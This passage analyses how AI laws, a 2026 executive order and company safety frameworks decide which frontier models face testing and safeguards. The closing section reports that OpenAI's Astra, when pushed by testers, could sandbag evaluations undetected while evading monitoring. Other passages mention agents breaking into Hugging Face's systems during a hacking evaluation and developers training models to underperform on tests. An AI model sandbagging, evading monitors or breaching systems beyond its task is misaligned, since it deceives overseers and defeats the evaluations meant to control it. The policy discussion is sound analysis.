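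Those conditions largely determine whether Sacks is right. If the draft keeps them, a start-up with $100 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending would be exempt until it grew into a large company, even if it trained a model with 10^26 operations. If the draft has dropped them, his warning is serious, because by Clark's estimate 10^25 operations cost only about $10 million in 2024, and the price has been falling.

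Sacks has a better point about the word "frontier", since the largest models passed 10^25 long ago. But in a rule with a high size condition, the compute threshold only has to exclude large companies that train only small models; it doesn't have to identify the frontier.

Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez had already answered a similar worry about the company's proposals for state laws. He told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold" of $500 million in annual revenue. The answer holds for most start-ups, but some AI companies have reached that revenue within a few years.

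*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes the official response to the leak, a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino listed four main criticisms, and the compute threshold was not among them. He was open to changing the "risk thresholds", but by this he meant the level of harm, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, not the test for which developers are covered.

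*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic would rewrite the passage that overrides some state laws. This was the only firm promise of revision, and Cimino did not offer to change the 10^25 training compute threshold.

Most of the critics wanted a stronger bill. According to thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. One weakness he named was that the draft contains almost no power to make regulations. Without that power, it is hard to see how an agency could update the thresholds after the yearly review that the framework recommends.

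### Regulating developers instead of models

Spending tests draw heavily on Ball and Ramakrishnan's 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They argue that frontier AI rules should apply to large developers, not to particular models or uses. A company's total yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute, might trigger the rules. They compare this to financial services and insurance, where regulators supervise the company because its products change too quickly to regulate one by one.

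Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that a threshold based on the training of one model leaves out two things that affect a system's abilities: the other models and software that developers now combine with it, and the computing power the system uses while running. They add that such thresholds go out of date, and they doubt that giving a regulator the power to update them would fully solve the problem.

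Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many risks come from a company's conduct rather than a model's properties. An employee might sabotage an internal safety system, or a rival might steal a secret training method. A rule that takes effect when a particular model crosses a threshold is badly suited to these risks, whereas a developer under continuous supervision has to manage them at all times. They think regulation's main task at present is to help policymakers and the public understand the risks, and that the best evidence is inside the five to ten American firms at the frontier.

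The Institute for Law & AI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* calls compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" for choosing models, provided legislators combine them with exemptions, tiers and capability tests. The California working group's remark about DeepSeek points to a more basic difficulty, since a company with a modest budget can produce a very capable model that a rule based only on spending would miss.

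A spending test also can't determine which models to examine. A large developer may have dozens, and testing all of them equally would waste effort on the weak ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements should concern the properties of models, but their trigger leaves the choice of models to the rules that follow. A law that counts all AI spending and has no compute condition may also cover a carmaker that spends $2 billion on self-driving software and has never trained a general-purpose model.

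The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework avoid the carmaker problem by covering only developers that also have a model above a compute threshold. This brings back some of the weaknesses of model-based rules. Under the House bill, a rich company whose best model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train has no duties, however it uses that model or combines it with others. Spending mainly determines how heavy the duties are for developers that pass the compute threshold.

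### The Senate and the next Congress

In July 2026, Newsquawk, citing Punchbowl, reported that Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had been close to agreement on a separate bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. By October they had drafted a bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Neither report gives the criteria for which models the bill would cover.

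Congress went into the November elections without passing a federal AI law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would then have to reintroduce it, and could reconsider the revenue condition and the ban on lowering the compute threshold.

The FRONTIER Act is meant to override the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to Trahan's office. Some companies would then have fewer duties than they do now, and others would have more. A developer with a frontier model, $600 million in annual revenue and $250 million in annual AI spending counts as large under California's law. Under the House bill, its three-year spending of $750 million would put it in the lowest tier, and it would no longer need a safety framework. A developer with $30 million in annual revenue and $500 million in annual AI spending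 would gain duties. Unless Congress acts first, the New York and Illinois laws will take effect on 1 January with their revenue tests intact.

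## The 2026 US executive order: designation by a classified capability test

Congress has not agreed on a federal coverage trigger, but President Trump created one by executive order in June 2026. Executive Order 14409 directs security agencies to measure how well AI models can hack into computer systems, and to set the level of ability above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer can then let the government examine the model before release. Unlike the 2023 order, the new one has no compute threshold, and it applies regardless of the developer's size.

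Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* links the order to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which in April found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. An early draft would have made the review mandatory, and the draft that Trump declined to sign in May would have given the government 90 days with each model. He postponed the signing because he did not want to endanger the US lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. The version he signed on 2 June makes the review voluntary and gives the government 30 days.

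### How the order selects a model

The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the procedure in section 3. It gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to prepare the following steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities".
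2. The NSA's director decides on the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power companies.

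The order does not separately define a covered frontier model. It only tells the agencies to determine "the threshold at which an AI model should be designated a 'covered frontier model'", so a model is covered if it scores above the threshold set by the NSA's director. Read literally, the text gives the director the decision about the threshold. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* interprets it as also giving the director the decision about each model, which is probably how it works in practice.

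The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which can come well before the public release. If a company plans to give a few banks and software firms access on 1 October, the government's window opens on 1 September, even if the public release is not until November.

No step is compulsory, and a developer that never contacts the government breaks no rule. The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use this section as their authority to require a licence, but their powers under other laws are unchanged. Some press accounts wrongly describe the clause as a ban on licensing.

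### What is known of the August framework

The White House met its deadline but published nothing. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft of the framework, which sets out how companies and agencies will work together. The order does not classify the framework, but a White House official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

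On 4 August officials went through the framework with a group of invited companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) from that day, based on people briefed on the meetings, is the best public account of the coverage rule. A covered frontier model must be closed-source, meaning the developer does not let others download it. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The sources said the framework does not clearly define either of the last two conditions.

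During the review, the company would limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Even the companies that saw the text are largely working from memory, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) in September.

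David Sacks, the Trump adviser who criticised Anthropic's draft bill, reads the trigger narrowly and thinks that only a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" should count. This phrase is not in the order, and it would work differently from a fixed threshold. If one company's model were designated in September and a rival finished an equally capable model in November, the second model would pass any fixed threshold that the first had passed, and it would also be state of the art. But it would not be a step change, because a model with the same abilities already existed.

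Sacks's reading makes sense if the first model is on general sale, since hackers would gain little from the second. It fails if the first developer has restricted access, as Anthropic did with Mythos, because the rival's release could then be the first to give ordinary criminals those abilities. His reading would also keep the number of reviews small, but that is not very important when the review is voluntary and would delay a wrongly included model by at most a month.

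Excluding downloadable (open-weight) models limits coverage more than any of this. The order refers simply to "AI models", so the exclusion came with the framework. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, promoted American open-source AI at a security conference on the day the White House told developers about the framework. The administration does not want to slow these models down. If someone finds a dangerous ability after release, the developer of a closed model can switch it off or restrict its customers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A check before release is therefore more useful for open-weight models than for the closed ones that the framework covers.

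No model is publicly known to have received the designation, and the order does not require the NSA to announce one. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that he did not name any participating company or say whether the agency had received an unreleased model.

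Some evidence suggests that reviews were under way by September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that the White House asked both companies to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official called this the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out". If that is accurate, the government is asking to test models because they are new and come from leading companies, whether or not they have passed the classified threshold.

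### Testing a model to find out whether to test it

A developer can work out its training compute and revenue, but not whether Executive Order 14409 covers its model, because the government holds both the benchmark and the threshold. The developer has to let the government test the model to learn whether the government wants to examine it. This need not be a serious flaw if the benchmark takes only a few hours and agencies reserve the 30-day review for the few models that score highly.

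Axios reported before the August meeting that companies wanted an early answer so that they could plan. The order lets them ask about unfinished models, but at the meeting officials reportedly encouraged them to submit versions as close to public release as possible. This is reasonable because later training can add abilities that an early version lacks, but it means companies get the answer only when the release date is near.

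Suppose a company plans to give its partners access on 1 October and submits a nearly finished model on 10 September. If the benchmark takes a week, the company learns on 17 September that the model is covered. The government then has 14 days with the model, unless the company delays its partners' access. To give the government the full 30 days, the company would have to submit the model by 25 August. Even that might be too late, because the order sets no deadline for the government to say whether a model is covered.

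Developers can run their own hacking tests first, and the largest have set capability levels for this purpose. But the scores are hard to interpret. A model that solves 60 per cent of a public set of hacking exercises might be far above or far below the NSA's threshold.

Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes a worry in the industry that companies outside the August meetings will not volunteer because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to. Some of these companies may never learn that their model would have qualified.

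Breaking Defense (2026) argues that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, only out of what follows. It quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who wrote that being labelled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all". This is true of models already on sale, which the NSA can use like any other customer. Before release, however, the agency needs the developer's help, because the order does not let it demand a model. Only developers that volunteer for the first test can be selected for the second, so the trigger cannot detect a dangerous model whose developer does not volunteer.

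Koopman also objected that a developer cannot see or contest the benchmark. The order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company cannot appeal its designation under the order itself. The European rules, by contrast, let a provider present evidence and ask for reassessment.

### The argument over secrecy

A developer that wants to avoid review can train its model to do badly on a public test. Heim and Koessler raised this concern about capability tests in general. A classified benchmark makes this harder because the developer does not know which tasks to prepare for.

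Secrecy also protects the government's own knowledge. Tech Policy Press acknowledges that a published benchmark could show adversaries what the government can detect. If the NSA bases some tasks on software flaws that it has found but not disclosed, publishing those tasks would reveal exploitable flaws to attackers.

These are strong reasons for hiding the tasks but weaker ones for hiding the rest of the scheme, which the White House has also withheld.

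| Part of the scheme | Status | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | Classified | Agencies; assessments go to developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Threshold | Classified, according to press reports | The same |
| Framework for companies | Unclassified but unpublished | Companies that the White House briefed |
| Names of designated models | No duty to publish | Unknown |

The NSA could describe its threshold in general terms without revealing any test tasks. For example, it might say that the threshold covers models that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. A developer could compare that description with its own results and make a reasonable guess about whether its model is covered. Such a general description would not much help a developer trying to stay just below the threshold. Publishing the framework would be even less risky, because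 it deals mainly with confidentiality, secure storage and access.

Outsiders currently cannot judge whether the threshold is set at the right level. If a widely available model turned out to be very good at hacking, the public could not tell whether it had scored below the threshold, its developer had never submitted it, or officials had decided to overlook it. Tech Policy Press points out that the order requires no reports to Congress and leaves no way to obtain the information through freedom of information requests. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists warns against relying on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

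A secret threshold is also easier to apply unfairly. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in remarks quoted by Tom's Hardware of "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. He was talking about the government's role in choosing early partners, but the concern applies equally to a threshold that outsiders cannot check. At least one company, Anthropic, was already in such a conflict. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to relax limits on military use, and Anthropic sued.

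Smaller companies object to the secrecy on commercial grounds. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warning that the government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a left-right coalition that wants the framework published. The case for publishing the framework is persuasive because the White House has already shown it to the largest developers. Publishing it would not require publishing the benchmark, and members of Congress with security clearance could check the threshold in private.

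### What a cyber test leaves out

The order's benchmark measures only hacking. A model that could guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon would not be designated for that ability. The 2023 order used a cruder trigger, but it called for companies' test results on biological weapons as well as cyberattacks. Biometric Update fairly describes the 2026 order as a cybersecurity measure rather than general AI regulation, though the term "covered frontier model" suggests something broader.

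For large general-purpose models, the gap may be modest, because a model that is among the best at finding software flaws will often be among the best at biology too. A cyber test would therefore select many of the models that should be checked for biological risk. The review might still miss that risk, because the order does not specify what agencies should look for during the 30 days. Specialised tools are a more serious omission. A program trained on protein sequences may be unable to write working software, so a hacking test would not select it.

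The sources who described the framework to Axios spoke of "national security risks" in general, so officials may consider more than hacking. A developer cannot rely on this until the framework is public. A broader condition would also be hard to reconcile with the order, which bases the designation on a benchmark of cyber ability.

### Testing agreements with five developers

The Commerce Department already had a simpler arrangement, in which its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models from companies that have signed agreements with it. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed theirs in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that both remained in force in updated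 form.

The agreements provide for testing before and after release. Developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who gets only refusals learns little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards.

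Here a company is covered once it signs an agreement. It knows whether it has signed, so it does not need a preliminary test or an estimate of its compute. Testers can also examine risks other than hacking. The weakness is that coverage depends on which companies the government approached and which were willing to sign. A new laboratory with a very capable model has no duty to sign, and it is outside the scheme until it does.

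The executive order may change little for the five signatories. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. If so, the order's main addition would be the NSA's classified threshold, which the government could use to decide which of those companies' models to examine more closely.

The public has been learning less from CAISI's tests. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd asked about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings. In November the Associated Press reported that officials had asked the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office (carried by América TeVé as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*). The centre has no permanent director and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth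 of its British counterpart's budget. A contract can settle which companies are covered, but the centre may not have enough money to test all of their models thoroughly.

The White House has since made a second arrangement, an AI accord that also relies on companies signing up. Signatories agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The signatories at the Thursday meeting included Meta and Nvidia, which were not among the five developers with testing agreements in May. Microsoft, which had a testing agreement, was not listed among them.

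### The suspension of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the government used export controls rather than the executive order to restrict two AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited national security, and Anthropic said it would disable both models for all customers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, reported this on 13 June, eleven days after Trump signed the executive order and seven weeks before the benchmark was due.

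American customers also lost access, although export controls are meant to restrict what foreigners can obtain. According to Defense One, parts of the NSA lost access too, which temporarily left the agency responsible for judging dangerous cyber abilities without one of the strongest models to study.

The controls applied to named products, so other developers could not tell from them which abilities had caused the government to act, or whether their own models might be next. The controls also took effect after the models had reached customers, whereas the order is meant to let officials examine models before then.

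Two weeks later the government was deciding who could use new models. On 26 June OpenAI said it was restricting the release of a new model at the administration's request. Hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) calls this vetting unprecedented. By late August the administration had lifted the restrictions affecting access to Anthropic's models.

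This does not contradict the order's statement about licensing, which covers only what section 3 authorises. It does change what "voluntary" means for a company with a powerful new model. The company can decline the 30-day review, but it knows that the government has already used export controls to restrict a competitor's models after release.

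## Company commitments: thresholds the developers define themselves

Two years before Trump's order, many of the same developers promised to assess their most advanced models under rules they would write themselves. Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at a summit that Britain and South Korea co-hosted in Seoul. The largest signatories have since published frameworks that set out which of their models they evaluate and which abilities require stronger safeguards.

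### The promise made at Seoul

The commitments cover "frontier AI", which they define as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The definition contains no figure for compute, revenue or test scores. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that an earlier, otherwise identical version referred to "today's most advanced models". Removing "today's" means the standard rises as models improve.

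The EU's definition of a systemic-risk model is relative in the same way, but the EU also presumes that models trained with more than a set amount of compute qualify, and it lets the European Commission designate models. Under the Seoul commitments, no authority can rule on whether a model qualifies, so the developer decides.

A relative definition of frontier AI can leave out a dangerous model. Suppose the best model of 2025 could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and another company releases an equally capable model in 2027. If the leading models are far ahead by then, the new one may not qualify as frontier AI, even though it could do the same harm.

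Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists signatories including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) also lists Meta. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

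The signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, including before release, and to set thresholds above which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced. The text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* commits them not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company may define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place or by how people will use the model, so two companies can keep the same promise with very different thresholds.

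### Which new models the companies evaluate

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching one of its capability thresholds, unless an existing report addresses the risks. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and agents used only inside the company if they substantially extend what AI can do. A distilled model is covered only if its abilities increase unexpectedly. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, decides doubtful cases.

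OpenAI first runs automated tests on every covered model. It tests a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, to find out what a determined attacker could get from the model. If the results are worrying or unclear, its advisory group can ask for a closer examination, such as expert testing or a laboratory study.

OpenAI addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the models that California law defines as frontier models and those that the EU classes as systemic-risk models. The Preparedness Framework does not depend on these legal compute thresholds, so the two documents can cover different models. For example, a general-purpose model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to be a systemic-risk model under EU law. If it were much less capable than OpenAI's flagship, OpenAI could decide that it had no plausible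 chance of reaching a capability threshold. A model built for hacking with 5 × 10^24 operations would be below both legal compute thresholds, but the Preparedness Framework should cover it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. The company's approach centers on regular Risk Reports that cover all of its models together. It also publishes a system card, a report on tests and safeguards, for each new model. According to *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, the company must discuss how a new model affects the previous Risk Report if the model is "significantly more capable".

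Company commitments rely heavily on comparison with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. Anthropic still evaluated Opus 5 before release, but the comparison gave it a reason to expect no new danger. This reasoning is sound if the earlier assessment was right, but any mistake in that assessment carries over to every model that Anthropic compares with Fable 5.

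Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and again if a later version is materially more capable. Meta's February 2025 framework uses a relative definition of frontier AI much like the one from Seoul.

### The earlier triggers based on effective compute

The first company frameworks had numerical triggers for evaluation. They used effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in training methods. If a company doubles its training compute and also adopts a method that gets the same ability from half as much compute, its effective compute rises fourfold:

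2 × 2 = 4

That increase would have triggered an evaluation under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, which called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. It would also have met the fourfold trigger for a comprehensive assessment in the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic separately required an assessment once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress, so its compute trigger would not have applied.

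These triggers suited a period when companies made models more capable mainly by training larger ones. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said that advances in reasoning could now produce new abilities with less training, and that it was releasing models more often. It therefore wanted automated tests that it could run on each covered release.

The terms "plausible chance", "significantly more capable" and "materially more capable" are more flexible than a multiple of compute and can cover an efficient model that a multiple would miss, but they are harder to enforce. Under the old rules, an employee with the training records could show that the company had passed a fourfold increase in compute without testing, whereas the company can now answer that it saw no plausible chance of a problem.

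### Which abilities require stronger safeguards

OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of ability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. Each has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High could make existing routes to severe harm considerably more dangerous, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at Critical could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

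For hacking, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

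| Company and version | Which models it evaluates | What triggers stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All its models together in Risk Reports; each new model in a system card | Named levels, including CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for new ones |
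| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | New frontier models before first release, and materially more capable versions | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as weapons and hacking |
| Meta, February 2025 | Models at or beyond the frontier | High: no release until the risk is lower. Critical: stop development |

The companies also decide how much harm counts as severe. OpenAI's framework covers harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's figures of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage are far lower, and OpenAI's governance framework uses similar figures to California's.

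Developers also choose which dangers their frameworks cover. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, explaining in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle the risk through usage rules and investigations instead. The subject returned in the governance framework because EU rules include large-scale manipulation. OpenAI still believes that monitoring after release may work better for this risk than testing beforehand.

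### Three thresholds with different jobs

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that compute, capability and risk thresholds are not substitutes for one another. Compute should be used only to pick out models for closer examination, as Heim and Koessler also argue. Capability is a better guide to danger and should be the main trigger for safeguards. A risk threshold directly limits the amount and likelihood of harm. In principle it is the best basis for release decisions, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis.

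Other industries already use risk thresholds. US aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. The British nuclear industry considers it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies use a risk threshold to help decide where to put their capability thresholds. Suppose a company decides that a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands. It estimates that 20 groups a year might attempt one. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most:

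10^-4 ÷ 20 = 5 × 10^-6, or 1 in 200,000

The capability threshold would be the point at which experts think the model raises a group's chance of success by more than 1 in 200,000. If safeguards stopped nine of every ten groups from getting help, the model could raise each remaining group's chance by 1 in 20,000 without increasing the overall risk, so the company could release a more capable model.

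The estimates are the weak point. If 200 groups might try instead of 20, the permitted increase is ten times smaller. Nobody can measure a change of 1 in 2 million in a terrorist group's chances. A company that wants to release its model also has a reason to choose the lower number of groups. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this incentive, but think fixing the acceptable risk in advance at least prevents a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

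They also found that companies setting capability thresholds looked mostly at whether a model could cause a disaster, not at how likely that was. This can make thresholds too strict, because it ignores other obstacles an attacker faces. But when nobody can estimate the likelihood well, a strict threshold may be the safer choice.

### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI had to apply its highest cyber level, Critical, for the first time in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments.

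Without waiting for a firmer answer, OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

According to OpenAI's governance framework, some evaluations can rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score on them does not prove that the model has it. A model that fails simple hacking exercises is probably not at the Critical level, but one that solves all of them might be, because the exercises no longer show the limit of its ability. OpenAI treats such a model as having crossed the threshold until better evidence shows whether it has. If it has not, OpenAI will have spent money and time on unnecessary safeguards.

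These commitments can require a lot of computing and delay training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's expanded monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored. The company had also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It took these steps partly because of Astra, but also because agents running another OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking evaluation in July.

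On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first model at the Critical cyber level. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

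Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra found new flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. It also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

This is strong evidence of unusual ability, but it does not exactly match the threshold, which refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI described attacks on one browser and one operating system. Its framework allows judgement based on all the available evidence, and OpenAI used that discretion to reach the stricter finding.

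Despite the finding, OpenAI launched Astra two days later, after concluding that its safeguards were sufficient. It initially limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In tests that tried to get around the models' cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and Sol refused 59 per cent. OpenAI relied on further layers of monitoring to catch the requests that Astra did not refuse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

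In November, OpenAI also gave a Critical cybersecurity rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed to find and exploit security flaws, and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI uses the Critical rating mainly to decide who may use which abilities, and under what supervision.

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In it, OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August OpenAI was still planning the update, and some Astra training was continuing under the new controls. OpenAI could argue that those controls were the required safeguards. But it wrote the rule, designed the controls and decided that they were enough, so outsiders had no independent ruling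 on whether it had kept its promise.

### Claude Opus 5.5: at CB-1 but not CB-2

In September 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the company's CB-1 level, which covers help with making known chemical and biological weapons, and therefore needed safeguards against such help. The model had not reached CB-2, so it did not need the stronger precautions for that level. CB-2 covers new weapons, and applies if a model would let a well-resourced team do without the extremely specialised experts that such a project normally needs.

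Anthropic had already faced a similar decision at the lower level, where uncertainty was enough to trigger precautions, as it was with Astra in August. The *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with biological weapons, so the company released it under a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3.

Showing that a model has not reached CB-2 is harder than showing that it has. One clear example can demonstrate an ability, but a failed test may only mean that the testers asked the wrong questions or gave up too early. Anthropic placed another of its models, Claude Mythos 5.1, below CB-2. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis, found that most of the case for this rested on tests run by people, in which models had failed to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or a reliable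 sense of when their technical advice was sound. The newest automated test for CB-2, on designing RNA sequences, dated from May.

Human testers can notice weaknesses that an automated score would miss, including poor judgement, which matters because judgement is what a team without a leading expert would lack. But their results depend on their skill and the time they have. A developer that updates its models every few weeks will also struggle to repeat months of expert testing for each update.

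Anthropic also changed its definition of CB-2 in 2026. The earlier version referred to a model's help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the version that took effect on 26 May instead requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. On its face, the new wording is harder to meet, though Anthropic calls it a clarification. A model that halves the time a competent team needs but cannot replace its chief scientist might have met the old definition but would probably fall short of the new one.

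The new definition took effect two days before Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. The timing does not prove that Anthropic changed the level to suit a model, and vague definitions need clarifying. But a reader who sees that a later model "did not reach CB-2" cannot tell whether it would have reached that level under the original definition.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, also puts less emphasis on ruling a threshold in or out and more on assessing overall risk, according to *Section 2*. This suits cases where the evidence is mixed, but it weakens the rule that uncertainty triggers safeguards, because uncertainty becomes one consideration among several. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with Anthropic's decision on that model in February but warned that the process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for Opus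 5.

### What developers know, and what they stand to gain

The best argument for letting developers judge their own models is that they know those models better than anyone else. They can test unfinished versions, remove safeguards that would hide an ability, and compare a model with its predecessors. They can also act quickly. OpenAI placed new restrictions on Astra within days of worrying test results, while the European Commission has no deadline for deciding whether to exempt a model above its compute threshold.

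OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI had not seen Astra do this without being pushed as a general pattern, and the model received the highest rating anyway. But a low test score from a similar model would now be weaker evidence that the model is below a threshold.

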